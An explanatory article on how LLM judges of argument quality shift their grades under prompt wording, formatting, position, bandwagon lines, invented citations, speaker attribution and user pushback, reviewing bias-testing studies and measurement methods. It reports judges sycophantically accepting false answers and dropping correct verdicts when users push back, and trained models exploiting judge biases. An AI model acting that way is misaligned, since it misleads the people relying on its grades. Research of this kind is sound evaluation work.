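# How LLM judges of argument quality are swayed by prompts, formatting and social cues

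## What is an LLM judge of arguments, and when is it being swayed?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to grade or compare texts. When the texts are arguments, the grade should depend on their reasoning. The judge is being swayed when its grade changes because of something else, which can be the prompt, the formatting or a social cue, while the reasoning stays the same.

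Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, graded 320 posts from online debate portals. One argues, roughly, that plastic water bottles pollute the land and hold only filtered tap water, so nobody should sell them outside emergencies. Suppose an evaluator pastes this post into a prompt with a rubric, which consists of a definition of the quality to assess and a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the model returns a 2. The evaluator then runs the prompt again with one extra line above the post: "Most readers found this comment convincing." This time the model returns a 3, although the premises and conclusion are the same. The extra line is a cue, meaning a feature of the text or prompt that may change the grade without changing the argument.

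Pointwise grading means scoring one text by itself, as in this example. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now outdated, to grade the same collection of posts this way. The prompt held the issue, the author's stance, the post, the definition of one quality and four options: high, medium, low and "cannot judge". In pairwise comparison, the prompt holds two texts and the judge picks the better one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges often pick a winner even when their own average scores for the two texts differ little, so a pairwise verdict can overstate the difference between two arguments. But pointwise scores shift easily with whatever else is in the prompt when there is no reference answer to anchor them.

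Such grades are already used in several settings. In model training, a judge can act as the reward model, whose scores decide which outputs training reinforces. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the trained model may then learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of writing better answers. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) adds that judges are also used to build benchmarks and select training data. For arguments in particular, *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) lists applications in debating technology, argument search, discussion moderation and writing support. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), Llama 3 models rank the arguments within a debate, and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B judge claims about Covid and the climate after AI debaters have argued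 about them. Teachers, reviewers and researchers face the same issue when they paste essays, manuscripts or forum threads into a chatbot and ask how good the reasoning is.

### What the grade should measure

Argument quality is how well a text supports its conclusion. Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed theories of argument quality from Aristotle onwards and grouped them under three headings. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this the most commonly adopted division in the field, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it to have LLMs compare arguments in pairs.

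- Logical quality, or cogency: the premises are acceptable, they are relevant to the conclusion, and together they are sufficient to draw it.
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: the text persuades its target audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language and good arrangement all contribute.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: the text helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections one can anticipate.

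A grader judging the bottle post's cogency asks whether pollution is reason enough for a ban. The post's effectiveness depends partly on whether its mention of Hurricane Katrina wins readers over, and its reasonableness depends partly on how it deals with the cost of a ban to the economy, which it ignores. The three experts gave the post 3, 2 and 2 for cogency, and 3, 1 and 2 for effectiveness.

Argument quality is not the same as truth. In formal logic a sound argument needs true premises, but the truth of a premise is often unclear, so theorists of everyday argument ask whether it is rational for the audience to believe the premise. A careful argument can still have a false conclusion, and "whales are mammals because they live in the sea" is a poor argument for a true one. Quality also differs from agreement, since a supporter of the ban can see that the post leaves objections unanswered.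 Wachsmuth and colleagues follow the philosopher Trudy Govier in holding that merit and popularity often do not go together. Effectiveness is the aspect of quality closest to popularity, because it means persuading people.

The three qualities are defined separately, but their grades tend to rise and fall together. Across the 304 posts that all the experts recognised as arguments, the overall grade correlated at 0.84 with cogency, 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.86 with reasonableness, and cogency correlated at 0.81 with effectiveness. A higher overall grade therefore gives little indication of which quality improved. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that LLM judges also often conflate distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance, so smoother prose may raise a score meant only for logic.

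### When a cue is a confound and when it is evidence

A confound is a cue that differs between texts and so distorts a comparison of their quality. The line about most readers is clearly a confound if the rubric is about cogency, because it adds no support to the conclusion.

Citations are harder because a judge that cannot open a link cannot tell a supporting source from a made-up address. A reply to the bottle post in the same collection argues that a ban would hurt a struggling economy and that bottled water has a better safety record than tap water. It ends with two web addresses, including one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If that page supports the safety claim, the link gives readers a reason to accept a premise, and the argument deserves a higher grade. If the author made the address up, it should not raise the grade.

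Whether a judge should respond to tone depends on the rubric. Emotional appeal and appropriate language are part of effectiveness, so they should affect a judgment of persuasion but not one of cogency. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a less clear case in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They rewrote the better of two answers in an angry tone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the other answer. It wrote that the angry answer was more direct and technically precise, but that the confrontational tone might put some users off. Ye and colleagues count this as bias, but they had asked the judge to consider helpfulness as well as accuracy, and an angry answer is arguably less helpful.

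Human graders also tend to give longer arguments higher grades. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' grades for the debate posts. A model that used only measures of length, such as word and sentence counts, missed the overall grade by an average of 0.36 points on the three-point scale. A model that used all eight types of feature, including content and style, did about as well, missing by 0.37, while always guessing the average grade missed by 0.45. Wachsmuth and Werner read this as a length bias in the collection, though they accept that a good argument may need some length. The grades alone cannot show how much of the advantage of longer posts was deserved.

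Whether a judge should consider an author's reputation depends on the purpose of the grade. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite earlier research that found that reputation affects how persuasive a forum post is. A karma score, the forum's running total of votes, is therefore useful evidence for predicting which post will change minds, but a confound when the goal is to determine which post reasons better.

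Lai and colleagues define bias in a judge as a systematic, non-random tendency that can pull its assessments away from objective and equitable standards. Under this definition, before calling a judge swayed, we need to check that its grades shift in a regular way and that nothing in the rubric justifies the shift.

### Counterfactual pairs, flip rates and repeats

To isolate a cue, researchers build a counterfactual pair: two versions of one item that differ only in the cue under test. They run the judge on both versions and compare the results. Let n be the number of items, yᵢ the verdict on the original version of item i, and ŷᵢ the verdict on the altered version. Then

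robustness rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

flip rate = 1 − robustness rate

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they do not. For instance, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports what happens on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers, when the two answers trade places. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, a robustness rate of 0.68. Models from the company MiniMax changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. For pointwise grades the average difference between the two scores is usually more informative than a flip rate, since it keeps the size and the direction of the shift.

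A raw flip rate can mislead because many judges can give different verdicts on the same input. LLMs normally pick each word with some randomness, which can change the verdict when the decision is close. The evaluator therefore has to first rerun the unaltered version and count how often the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of arguments, and its first verdicts split evenly between text A and text B. When the comparisons are repeated unchanged, 20 verdicts differ from the first run (10%). When a cue is attached to text B, 36 differ from the first run (18%). The cue therefore accounts for roughly 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18%. If 29 of the 36 changes go towards B and only 7 away from it, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce about as many changes in each direction.

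GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts when Ye and colleagues revealed which models had written the answers, but it also changed 14.4% when they repeated the test without altering anything. The first figure therefore doesn't show that the names had an effect.

The number of repeats also matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which covers 29 tasks, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly points out that if judges of computer code give varying verdicts under a fixed prompt, an apparent improvement or a ranking of models may be noise.

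However, a consistent judge is not necessarily a fair one, because a judge that always favours the text in the same position will repeat its verdicts almost perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in its comparison (0.992) but also one of the worst position biases (0.192). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar combination (0.988 and 0.125).

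Error can also look like bias. A judge that does not understand the material will guess, and its guesses will change with any alteration. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* deals with this by measuring bias only on items that the judge first got right. This requires a known correct answer, which is rarely available for arguments about policy or ethics.

### How CALM generates altered texts

Writing counterfactual pairs by hand is slow. Ye and colleagues automated the work in a framework called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), which covers twelve possible biases. For some biases, CALM changes the instructions to the judge. For others, a second LLM rewrites an answer under written guidelines that require it to preserve the original's meaning and correctness as far as possible while changing it enough to expose any bias.

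| Bias | What CALM changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Order of two, three or four answers | Robustness rate |
| Verbosity | Length of the worse answer, with no new content | Robustness rate |
| Compassion-fade | Names of the models behind the answers, hidden or shown | Robustness rate |
| Bandwagon | A statement that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer | Robustness rate |
| Distraction | An irrelevant remark, such as one assistant's love of pasta | Robustness rate |
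| Fallacy-oversight | Logic of the better answer, scrambled | Share of correct reactions |
| Authority | An invented book reference, quotation or web address | Robustness rate |
| Sentiment | A cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone | Robustness rate |
| Diversity | A stated identity for the author, such as refugee or Muslim | Robustness rate |
| Chain-of-thought | An instruction to solve the question step by step first | Change in accuracy |
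| Self-enhancement | Whether the judge or another model wrote the answer | Own score against other judges' scores |
| Refinement-aware | Revision history of an answer, hidden or shown | Relative change in score |

The judge gives a first verdict on each item, then judges both the unaltered item again and an altered version. What Ye and colleagues call the consistency rate is how often the two verdicts on the unaltered item agree, which gives a baseline for noise. The robustness rate is how often the verdict on the altered item agrees with the first verdict. Many tests also specify in advance what a fair judge would do. For example, if the rewriting model pads out the worse answer, the better answer should still win.

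In the fallacy test, by contrast, scrambling the logic changes the argument, so the judge should change its verdict. A high score on this test suggests that the judge responds to reasoning.

Ye and colleagues ran CALM on six judges accessed in the first half of 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-72B. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The standard prompt for comparing two answers already told the judge to ignore order, length and the names of the assistants, so judges that flipped their verdicts under those cues did so despite a warning.

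The method depends on the quality of the rewrites. Five students with training in language processing checked the rewrites for verbosity, fallacies and sentiment, and found the intended change in at least 98% of them. They also found an unintended extra bias in 7.2% of the lengthened answers and 9.8% of the scrambled ones. In those items, either the intended cue or the extra bias could cause a flip. Ye and colleagues report no such check for the invented citations.

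CALM's test material also limits what it can show about arguments. It consists of mathematics problems, school science questions, general-knowledge questions and ordinary requests to chatbots. Few of these resemble an essay or a debate, where two texts may be close in quality and no answer key exists. Ye and colleagues found larger effects on the chatbot requests than on the factual questions, and suggest that cues affect verdicts more when the answers are closer in quality. If they are right, flip rates from factual questions probably understate how often the same cue would change the verdict between two arguments of similar quality.

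## How closely do LLM grades of arguments match people's?

We need to know whether an LLM judge's grades track argument quality at all before asking how far a cue distorts them. Researchers usually check this by having models and people grade the same texts and measuring how closely the grades match. This is difficult for arguments because people often disagree about which ones are good.

### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on debate posts

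Mirzakhmedova and colleagues (2024) compared the grades that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to 304 debate posts with those of Wachsmuth and colleagues' three experts. They also recruited 108 undergraduates with no training in argumentation and gave them simplified definitions of 15 aspects of quality, such as cogency and clarity. They gave the models four types of prompt, using either the experts' or the students' definitions, with or without a request to explain the grade. They ran each prompt at least three times and counted every run as a separate annotator.

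The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the graders and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The experts reached only 0.40 among themselves and the students 0.37. Even the students' figure is somewhat flattering, because where a post had more than three sets of grades, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three that agreed best.

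Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed far better, with alphas between 0.73 and 0.99. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that LLMs grade arguments more consistently than people do. However, three runs of one model are more like one person grading three times than three different people, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that repeated runs can simulate different annotators. PaLM 2's consistency also fell from about 0.98 to below 0.80 when the prompt asked for an explanation.

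Agreement between models and people was lower and varied more. For this comparison, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only the posts that all three experts, or all three students, had graded the same. That left 134 of the 304 posts for the experts' overall grade. The highest alpha was 0.71, which PaLM 2 reached on appropriate language and on whether the argument helps people arrive at agreement. GPT-3.5 did worst on sufficiency, where it systematically disagreed with the experts. Sufficiency depends heavily on the reasoning itself, because it covers whether the premises are enough to draw the conclusion and whether the text rebuts counterarguments.

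The study also recommends LLMs as additional annotators, because adding five PaLM 2 runs to the experts' grades raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because five nearly identical sets of grades agree with each other whatever grades the experts gave. Adding just one PaLM 2 run lowered alpha to 0.37.

### Newer models on debate speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 later models on 631 opening speeches averaging about 600 words. IBM researchers had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate against people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and automatic systems produced the rest, some by generating text with GPT-2 and others by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 according to how far they agreed that it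 was a good opening speech for its side. The models received very similar instructions.

Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether a model could replace a human annotator. They took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and recalculated the pair's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B did slightly better.

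Any two people had rated few of the same speeches, so the study also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human rating. It used Kendall's tau-c, which is higher when the two rankings put more pairs of speeches in the same order. GPT-4.1 scored 0.66, GPT-4o 0.65, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.64 and Qwen-2.5-72B 0.62. The reasoning model o3 scored lower, at 0.53, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.40.

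The two measures do not always favour the same judge. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau-c (0.40 against 0.59). Sternlicht and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's distribution of scores, which was closer to the human one although its ranking was worse. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" without knowing which measure was used.

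The stronger models also graded more harshly than people, mainly on speeches from automatic systems. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. These low scores may be reasonable. One of the GPT-2 speeches argues for a higher fuel tax partly by claiming that it "will also reduce the cost of fuel", and a reader who follows the reasoning could fairly give it a 1. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out the extremes, which would account for part of the gap.

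Combining judges helped little. An ensemble of the 15 models with a tau-c above 0.5 scored 0.66, the same as GPT-4.1 alone. Combining models should cancel out some of their errors if those errors are unrelated, so this result suggests that the models make many of the same errors. Noise in the human ratings may also limit how high any judge can score.

### Research papers and the benchmark of a second expert

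*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) builds its comparison around the point that a model cannot reasonably be expected to agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. The human ratings came from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in public. The study covers 60 papers in economics and social science, and its agreement figures come from the 45 that both experts and GPT-5 Pro, a frontier reasoning model from OpenAI, had rated. GPT-5 Pro received each paper as a PDF with a single prompt that contained the experts' rubric and told it to ignore the authors' identity and institutions. It had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before rating the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria.

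The study reports agreement as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Two experts' overall ratings of the same paper correlated at 0.432. GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.517, but this comparison favours the model because averaging two experts removes some of their individual noise. After correcting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues put the model's figure at 0.444, about what a second expert would achieve. The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.26 to 0.70 for the model's uncorrected figure and from 0.13 to 0.66 for the experts'.

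| Criterion | Correlation between two experts | Correlation of GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average (uncorrected) | GPT-5 Pro's average rating minus the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.432 | 0.517 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.400 | 0.388 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.362 | 0.536 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.179 | 0.459 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.225 | 0.276 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.033 | 0.125 | −17.0 |
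| Relevance to global priorities | 0.130 | 0.429 | +6.1 |

GPT-5 Pro's uncorrected figure falls below the experts' only on "claims and evidence", which is arguably the criterion closest to cogency. The experts barely agreed with each other on "open science", so we can learn little about the model from a low correlation there.

GPT-5 Pro did worse on Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their order. It reached 0.342 on overall quality, compared with 0.565 between experts. One likely reason is that the model rated the best and worst papers too close to the middle, and papers with extreme ratings strongly affect this measure. Klotzbücher and colleagues also caution that the model's training data may have included some of the papers or discussions of them.

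The model and the experts can give similar ratings for different reasons. For 14 papers, Klotzbücher and colleagues compared the problems the newer GPT-5.2 Pro listed with those the experts had raised. The model found nearly all the experts' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others. GPT-5.2 Pro also matched the two lists, so these results still need a human check.

### School essays

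*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five models on 235 argumentative essays by American school students. Two or three trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 6. The researchers measured the average absolute gap between each model's score and the raters' combined score, normalised to allow comparison across tasks with different scales. With the original rubric in a single prompt, the gap ranged from 0.119 for GPT-4o to 0.136 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is less than one point on the six-point scale.

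More elaborate methods helped little and sometimes increased the error. When Dev and colleagues had a model split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, the error rose for all five judges, though only slightly for GPT-4.1. Automatic prompt optimisation raised GPT-4o's error to 0.333, probably because it overfitted to artificial practice essays.

Three administrative assistants, who graded 47 essays each, had an average error of 0.159, so the best setups were somewhat more accurate than these non-experts. Dev and colleagues call this a preliminary pilot and calculated that it was too small to reliably detect a difference of the size they found. They tested no reasoning models, and a comparison with non-experts cannot show whether the models grade as well as trained raters.

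### Why high agreement does not rule out swaying

Together, these four studies give fairly good evidence that capable models' grades track human judgement of arguments. But they all compare grades of unaltered texts, without counterfactual pairs, and a judge that is easily swayed can still do well on that test.

One reason is that people may respond to the same wrong cue. The length bias that Wachsmuth and Werner saw in the experts' grades is a possible example. Suppose that quality Q and length C are unrelated and vary equally (each has variance 1), and that half of the effect of length leaks into people's grades, so that H = Q + 0.5C. The judge's grade is M = Q + bC, where b is how strongly length sways it. Leaving out random noise, the correlation between the two is

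r = (1 + 0.5b) / √(1.25 × (1 + b²))

A fair judge that ignores length (b = 0) has a correlation of 0.89 with people's grades. A judge with the same length bias as people (b = 0.5) has a correlation of 1.00, and one with twice their bias (b = 1) has 0.95. Choosing the judge that agrees most with people would therefore mean rejecting the only fair one. Correlations with forum karma have the same weakness if voters respond to something other than the reasoning.

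Adding a constant to a judge's grades also leaves correlations unchanged, so a judge that gives every text ten extra points correlates with people's grades just as well as before. A shift can also be hard to detect from the correlation when it affects only the texts that carry a cue. In the following invented example, we assume the human grades for eight essays are fair, and four of the essays contain a made-up citation. The judge adds 8 points to the human grade for those four and matches the human grade for the rest.

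| Essay | Made-up citation | Human grade | Judge's grade | Human rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| B | yes | 45 | 53 | 7 | 6 |
| C | no | 50 | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| D | yes | 55 | 63 | 5 | 4 |
| E | no | 60 | 60 | 4 | 5 |
| F | yes | 65 | 73 | 3 | 2 |
| G | no | 70 | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| H | yes | 75 | 83 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / (8 × 63) = 0.93. Pearson's correlation is 0.95. The judge has overrated every essay with a made-up citation, even though most evaluators would be happy with either correlation. It also prefers B to C, D to E and F to G, while people prefer the essay without the citation in each pair. The average difference between judge and people is only 4 points, half the real effect of a citation, because the average includes essays without one.

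Klotzbücher and colleagues report the average difference alongside the correlation, which shows that GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings are on average 6.4 points higher than the experts'. But the average difference doesn't show whether the model overrates every paper or rewards a feature that many of the papers share.

Finally, a judge can agree well with people on average and still fail on the contested texts. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of arguments, 80 with an obvious winner and 20 that are close. If it gets the 80 right and always picks the longer text in the other 20, and the longer text is better half the time, it will still agree with people on 90 pairs. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared grades only on posts where the human graders were unanimous, which leaves out the contested cases. The debate speeches range from expert performances to GPT-2 text that barely makes sense, so some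 of the agreement there comes from easy distinctions. Good agreement on those speeches also does not guarantee good grades for new kinds of text. Five of the strongest judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human debaters, but Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches for comparison. If Ye and colleagues are right that cues affect verdicts more when two answers are close in quality, evaluators should measure agreement separately on close pairs.

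## How much does the wording of the request change the grade?

The agreement figures in those studies hold for the prompts the researchers used. An evaluator can change parts of a judging prompt, such as the question, the rubric, the scale labels, any model answer or the order of the texts, without changing the argument. The evaluator can also keep talking to the judge after it gives its verdict.

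### When should a different wording change the grade?

Some changes in wording ought to change the grade. Suppose an evaluator asks how controversial the post about bottled water is, and then how cogent it is. Readers may disagree fiercely about a ban even if the argument for it is weak, so a judge that returns the same number for both questions has probably ignored one of them. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, judges graded chatbots' answers to political questions under two rubrics, one for hedging and one for refusal. Under the refusal rubric, caveats have no bearing on whether an answer complies with the request, so an answer that complies but is full of caveats should score high for hedging and low for refusal.

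Sensitivity to wording is harmful when two prompts ask for the same thing but produce different grades. It is hard to be sure that they do ask for the same thing, because even similar questions can differ in meaning. "Is this convincing?" is closer to effectiveness, for example, while "Is this well reasoned?" is closer to cogency. The Meta researchers therefore avoided paraphrases and instead added 64 random characters to the prompt, inside a tag with an instruction to ignore them. They ran each item ten times with new characters, and this changed between 2.4% and 11.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

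*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini Flash, using only rewordings of a safety policy that the researchers had certified as equivalent. The judges mostly changed their verdicts on different items. For any two judges, both changed their verdict on fewer than a fifth of the items where at least one did. An evaluator who has found a wording that works well with one judge therefore has to test it again after switching to another.

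### The rubric, the score labels and the model answer

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges score chatbot answers from 1 to 5, keeping the answers fixed while changing the rest of the prompt. The baseline prompt described the scores in ascending order, used ordinary numerals and contained no model answer. The altered prompts listed the scores in descending or random order, replaced the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or added a model answer marked as deserving a 5. The table shows the share of scores that differed from the baseline on BiGGen Bench, a collection of 2,780 answers that people had also scored.

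| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Model answer marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

These are large effects for changes that leave the meaning of the rubric intact, but most of the changed scores moved only a little. When GPT-4o read the rubric in descending order, its scores shifted by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points per changed score. Some of the changes are probably noise. Li and colleagues turned off the random choice of words but report no repeat runs of the baseline prompt. The judges in *Jagged Judges* changed between 1.1% and 11.7% of their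 verdicts over ten identical runs, even with random word choice turned off wherever the model allowed it.

Rewording a prompt can change many scores without making them less accurate overall. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.567 with the human scores under the baseline prompt, 0.584 with the rubric in descending order and 0.595 with it in random order. Nearly a quarter of the scores changed, but agreement with people rose slightly. This is possible because a judge with a correlation of 0.57 already makes many errors, and a new prompt may replace some of them with others. The changes may hardly affect a comparison of two chatbots over thousands of answers, but a student with one essay could get a different mark because the teacher listed the scores in the opposite order.

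Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as a descending rubric or letter grades, and advise against random order. Their results only weakly support this advice. Random order gave GPT-4o its best correlation on BiGGen Bench, letter grades helped DeepSeek-V3 but not GPT-4o, and most of the gains were around 0.02. There is better support for the finding that larger models score more consistently, since Qwen3-8B changed more scores than Qwen3-32B under nearly every alteration. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

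Including a model answer changed more scores than anything else for four of the five judges, but it also gave them some of their highest correlations with human scores. Much of this sensitivity is useful, because a sample of top-quality work shows the judge what the scale means. But when Li and colleagues added a model answer marked 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the graded answer a score close to that mark.

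A model answer carries a further risk when the judge is grading arguments. Many of the instructions in this study have a recognisably good response, but a strong essay can take either side of a contested question. If the model answer supports a ban on bottled water, the judge may give higher grades to other essays that support it. An evaluator could check this by giving the judge two model answers of equal quality in turn, one for each side, and comparing the resulting grades.

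### Which text comes first

A pairwise comparison has to put one text before the other, and many judges favour a position. To expose this position effect, the evaluator runs every comparison twice, swapping the texts the second time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of essays, each with one essay by Xu and one by Young:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Xu's essay wins both times | 45 |
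| Young's essay wins both times | 40 |
| The essay shown first wins both times | 12 |
| The essay shown second wins both times | 3 |

The flip rate is 15%, and the split of 12 to 3 suggests a preference for the first position. Xu would have won 57 to 43 if Xu's essay had always come first, but Young would have won 52 to 48 if Young's had.

The direction of the effect differs between judges. In one task in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), judges decided which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. When a change in presentation led them to change their answers, 22 judges switched mostly to the option shown first and 7 mostly to the other. For the median judge, 61.5% of the changed answers went to the first option. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for position by assuming that every judge favours the first text.

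Recent large models can be much steadier than Qwen3-1.7B, which had a flip rate of 32%. In *Jagged Judges*, the judge read two arguments for opposite verdicts on an item, for example that a chatbot's reply was safe and that it was unsafe. Swapping the order of the arguments changed from 1.9% of verdicts (GPT-5.4) to 6.4% (Gemini 3 Flash). The rate varied greatly by task. On yes-or-no verdicts, it averaged 0.3% across all nine judges for deciding whether an answer hedged and 10.8% for deciding whether a machine had written a text. The judges were classifying the item rather than choosing the better argument, so their low rates don't guarantee a small position effect when two essays are close in quality.

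### Whether the request mentions a speaker

A request can ask the judge whether a claim is correct or whether the person making it is correct. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, compared the two wordings on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that supplies a true and a false answer to each question. In the statement version, the judge read a statement that a given answer to the question was correct and decided whether the statement was right. In the speaker version, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the answer, and the judge decided whether Speaker 2 was correct. The table shows how often five small models accepted the true and false answers.

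| Judge | True answer, as a statement | True answer, from a speaker | False answer, as a statement | False answer, from a speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 19.7% | 32.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 9.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

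GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 all became more willing to agree when the answer came from a speaker, whether or not the answer was true. Their ability to tell true answers from false ones changed much less. GPT-4o mini accepted true answers 40.5 percentage points more often than false ones in the statement version and 42.4 points more often in the speaker version. Its overall accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 71.2%, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss the increase in agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, became slightly more critical of speakers.

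Rabbani and colleagues interpret the extra agreement as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Part of it may simply come from the wording. Calling something "the correct answer" suggests that no other answer would do, but a speaker can be correct without giving the only or best answer, so a careful judge could reject the first claim and accept the second. This explanation works less well for the false answers, which GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 also accepted more often from a speaker.

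When someone writes "this is my essay", the text belongs to the person who will read the grade, unlike text attributed to Speaker 2, so a judge that tries to please its user may grade it more generously. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, made a related comparison between an argument that comes from the user and the same argument with no stated source. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases in which two models reasoned to different answers. In one condition, the user replied to a model's answer with the other model's reasoning. In the second, the model saw both answers side by side in a new session and was asked to pick the more accurate one.

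Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came from the user than when the two answers appeared side by side, though for DeepSeek-V3 the difference was too small to rule out chance. Llama 3.3 70B adopted it in 86.0% of cases when it came from the user and 56.5% side by side, and GPT-4.1 in 36.2% and 26.5%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 37.6% from the user and 46.1% side by side. The user was also rejecting the model's own earlier answer, so the test combines the effects of ownership and disagreement and does not measure how many points the words "my essay" would add to a first grade.

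A request can also reveal what the evaluator expects to find. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) told four LLM judges that someone had already found a particular fault in the item. Without this remark, the judges had similar accuracy (70.5% to 76.3%). They differed mainly in how often the remark made them abandon a correct verdict. Qwen3-235B did so on 36 of 47 items in one small dataset. An evaluator who asks a judge to explain why an essay's logic is weak may similarly be supplying the verdict.

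### Arguing with the judge after the verdict

Most automated grading stops at the first verdict, but people who use a chatbot can dispute its grade. A student may reply that the mark seems low, or a cautious teacher may ask whether the chatbot is sure. Kim and Khashabi compared several ways of challenging a model's answer and measured how often, on average, eight models adopted the opposing answer.

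| Form of the challenge | All cases | When the first answer was right | When the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side in a new session | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Formal reply with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal reply with only the answer | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

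The formal answer-only reply and the blunt "The answer should be C" both give no reasons, but the models accepted the blunt version more than three times as often. Kim and Khashabi attribute its success to its casual, assertive style. The formal version also asked the model to consider its prior analysis, which may have helped it keep its original answer. Either way, the wording had a greater effect than a full page of reasoning would have had.

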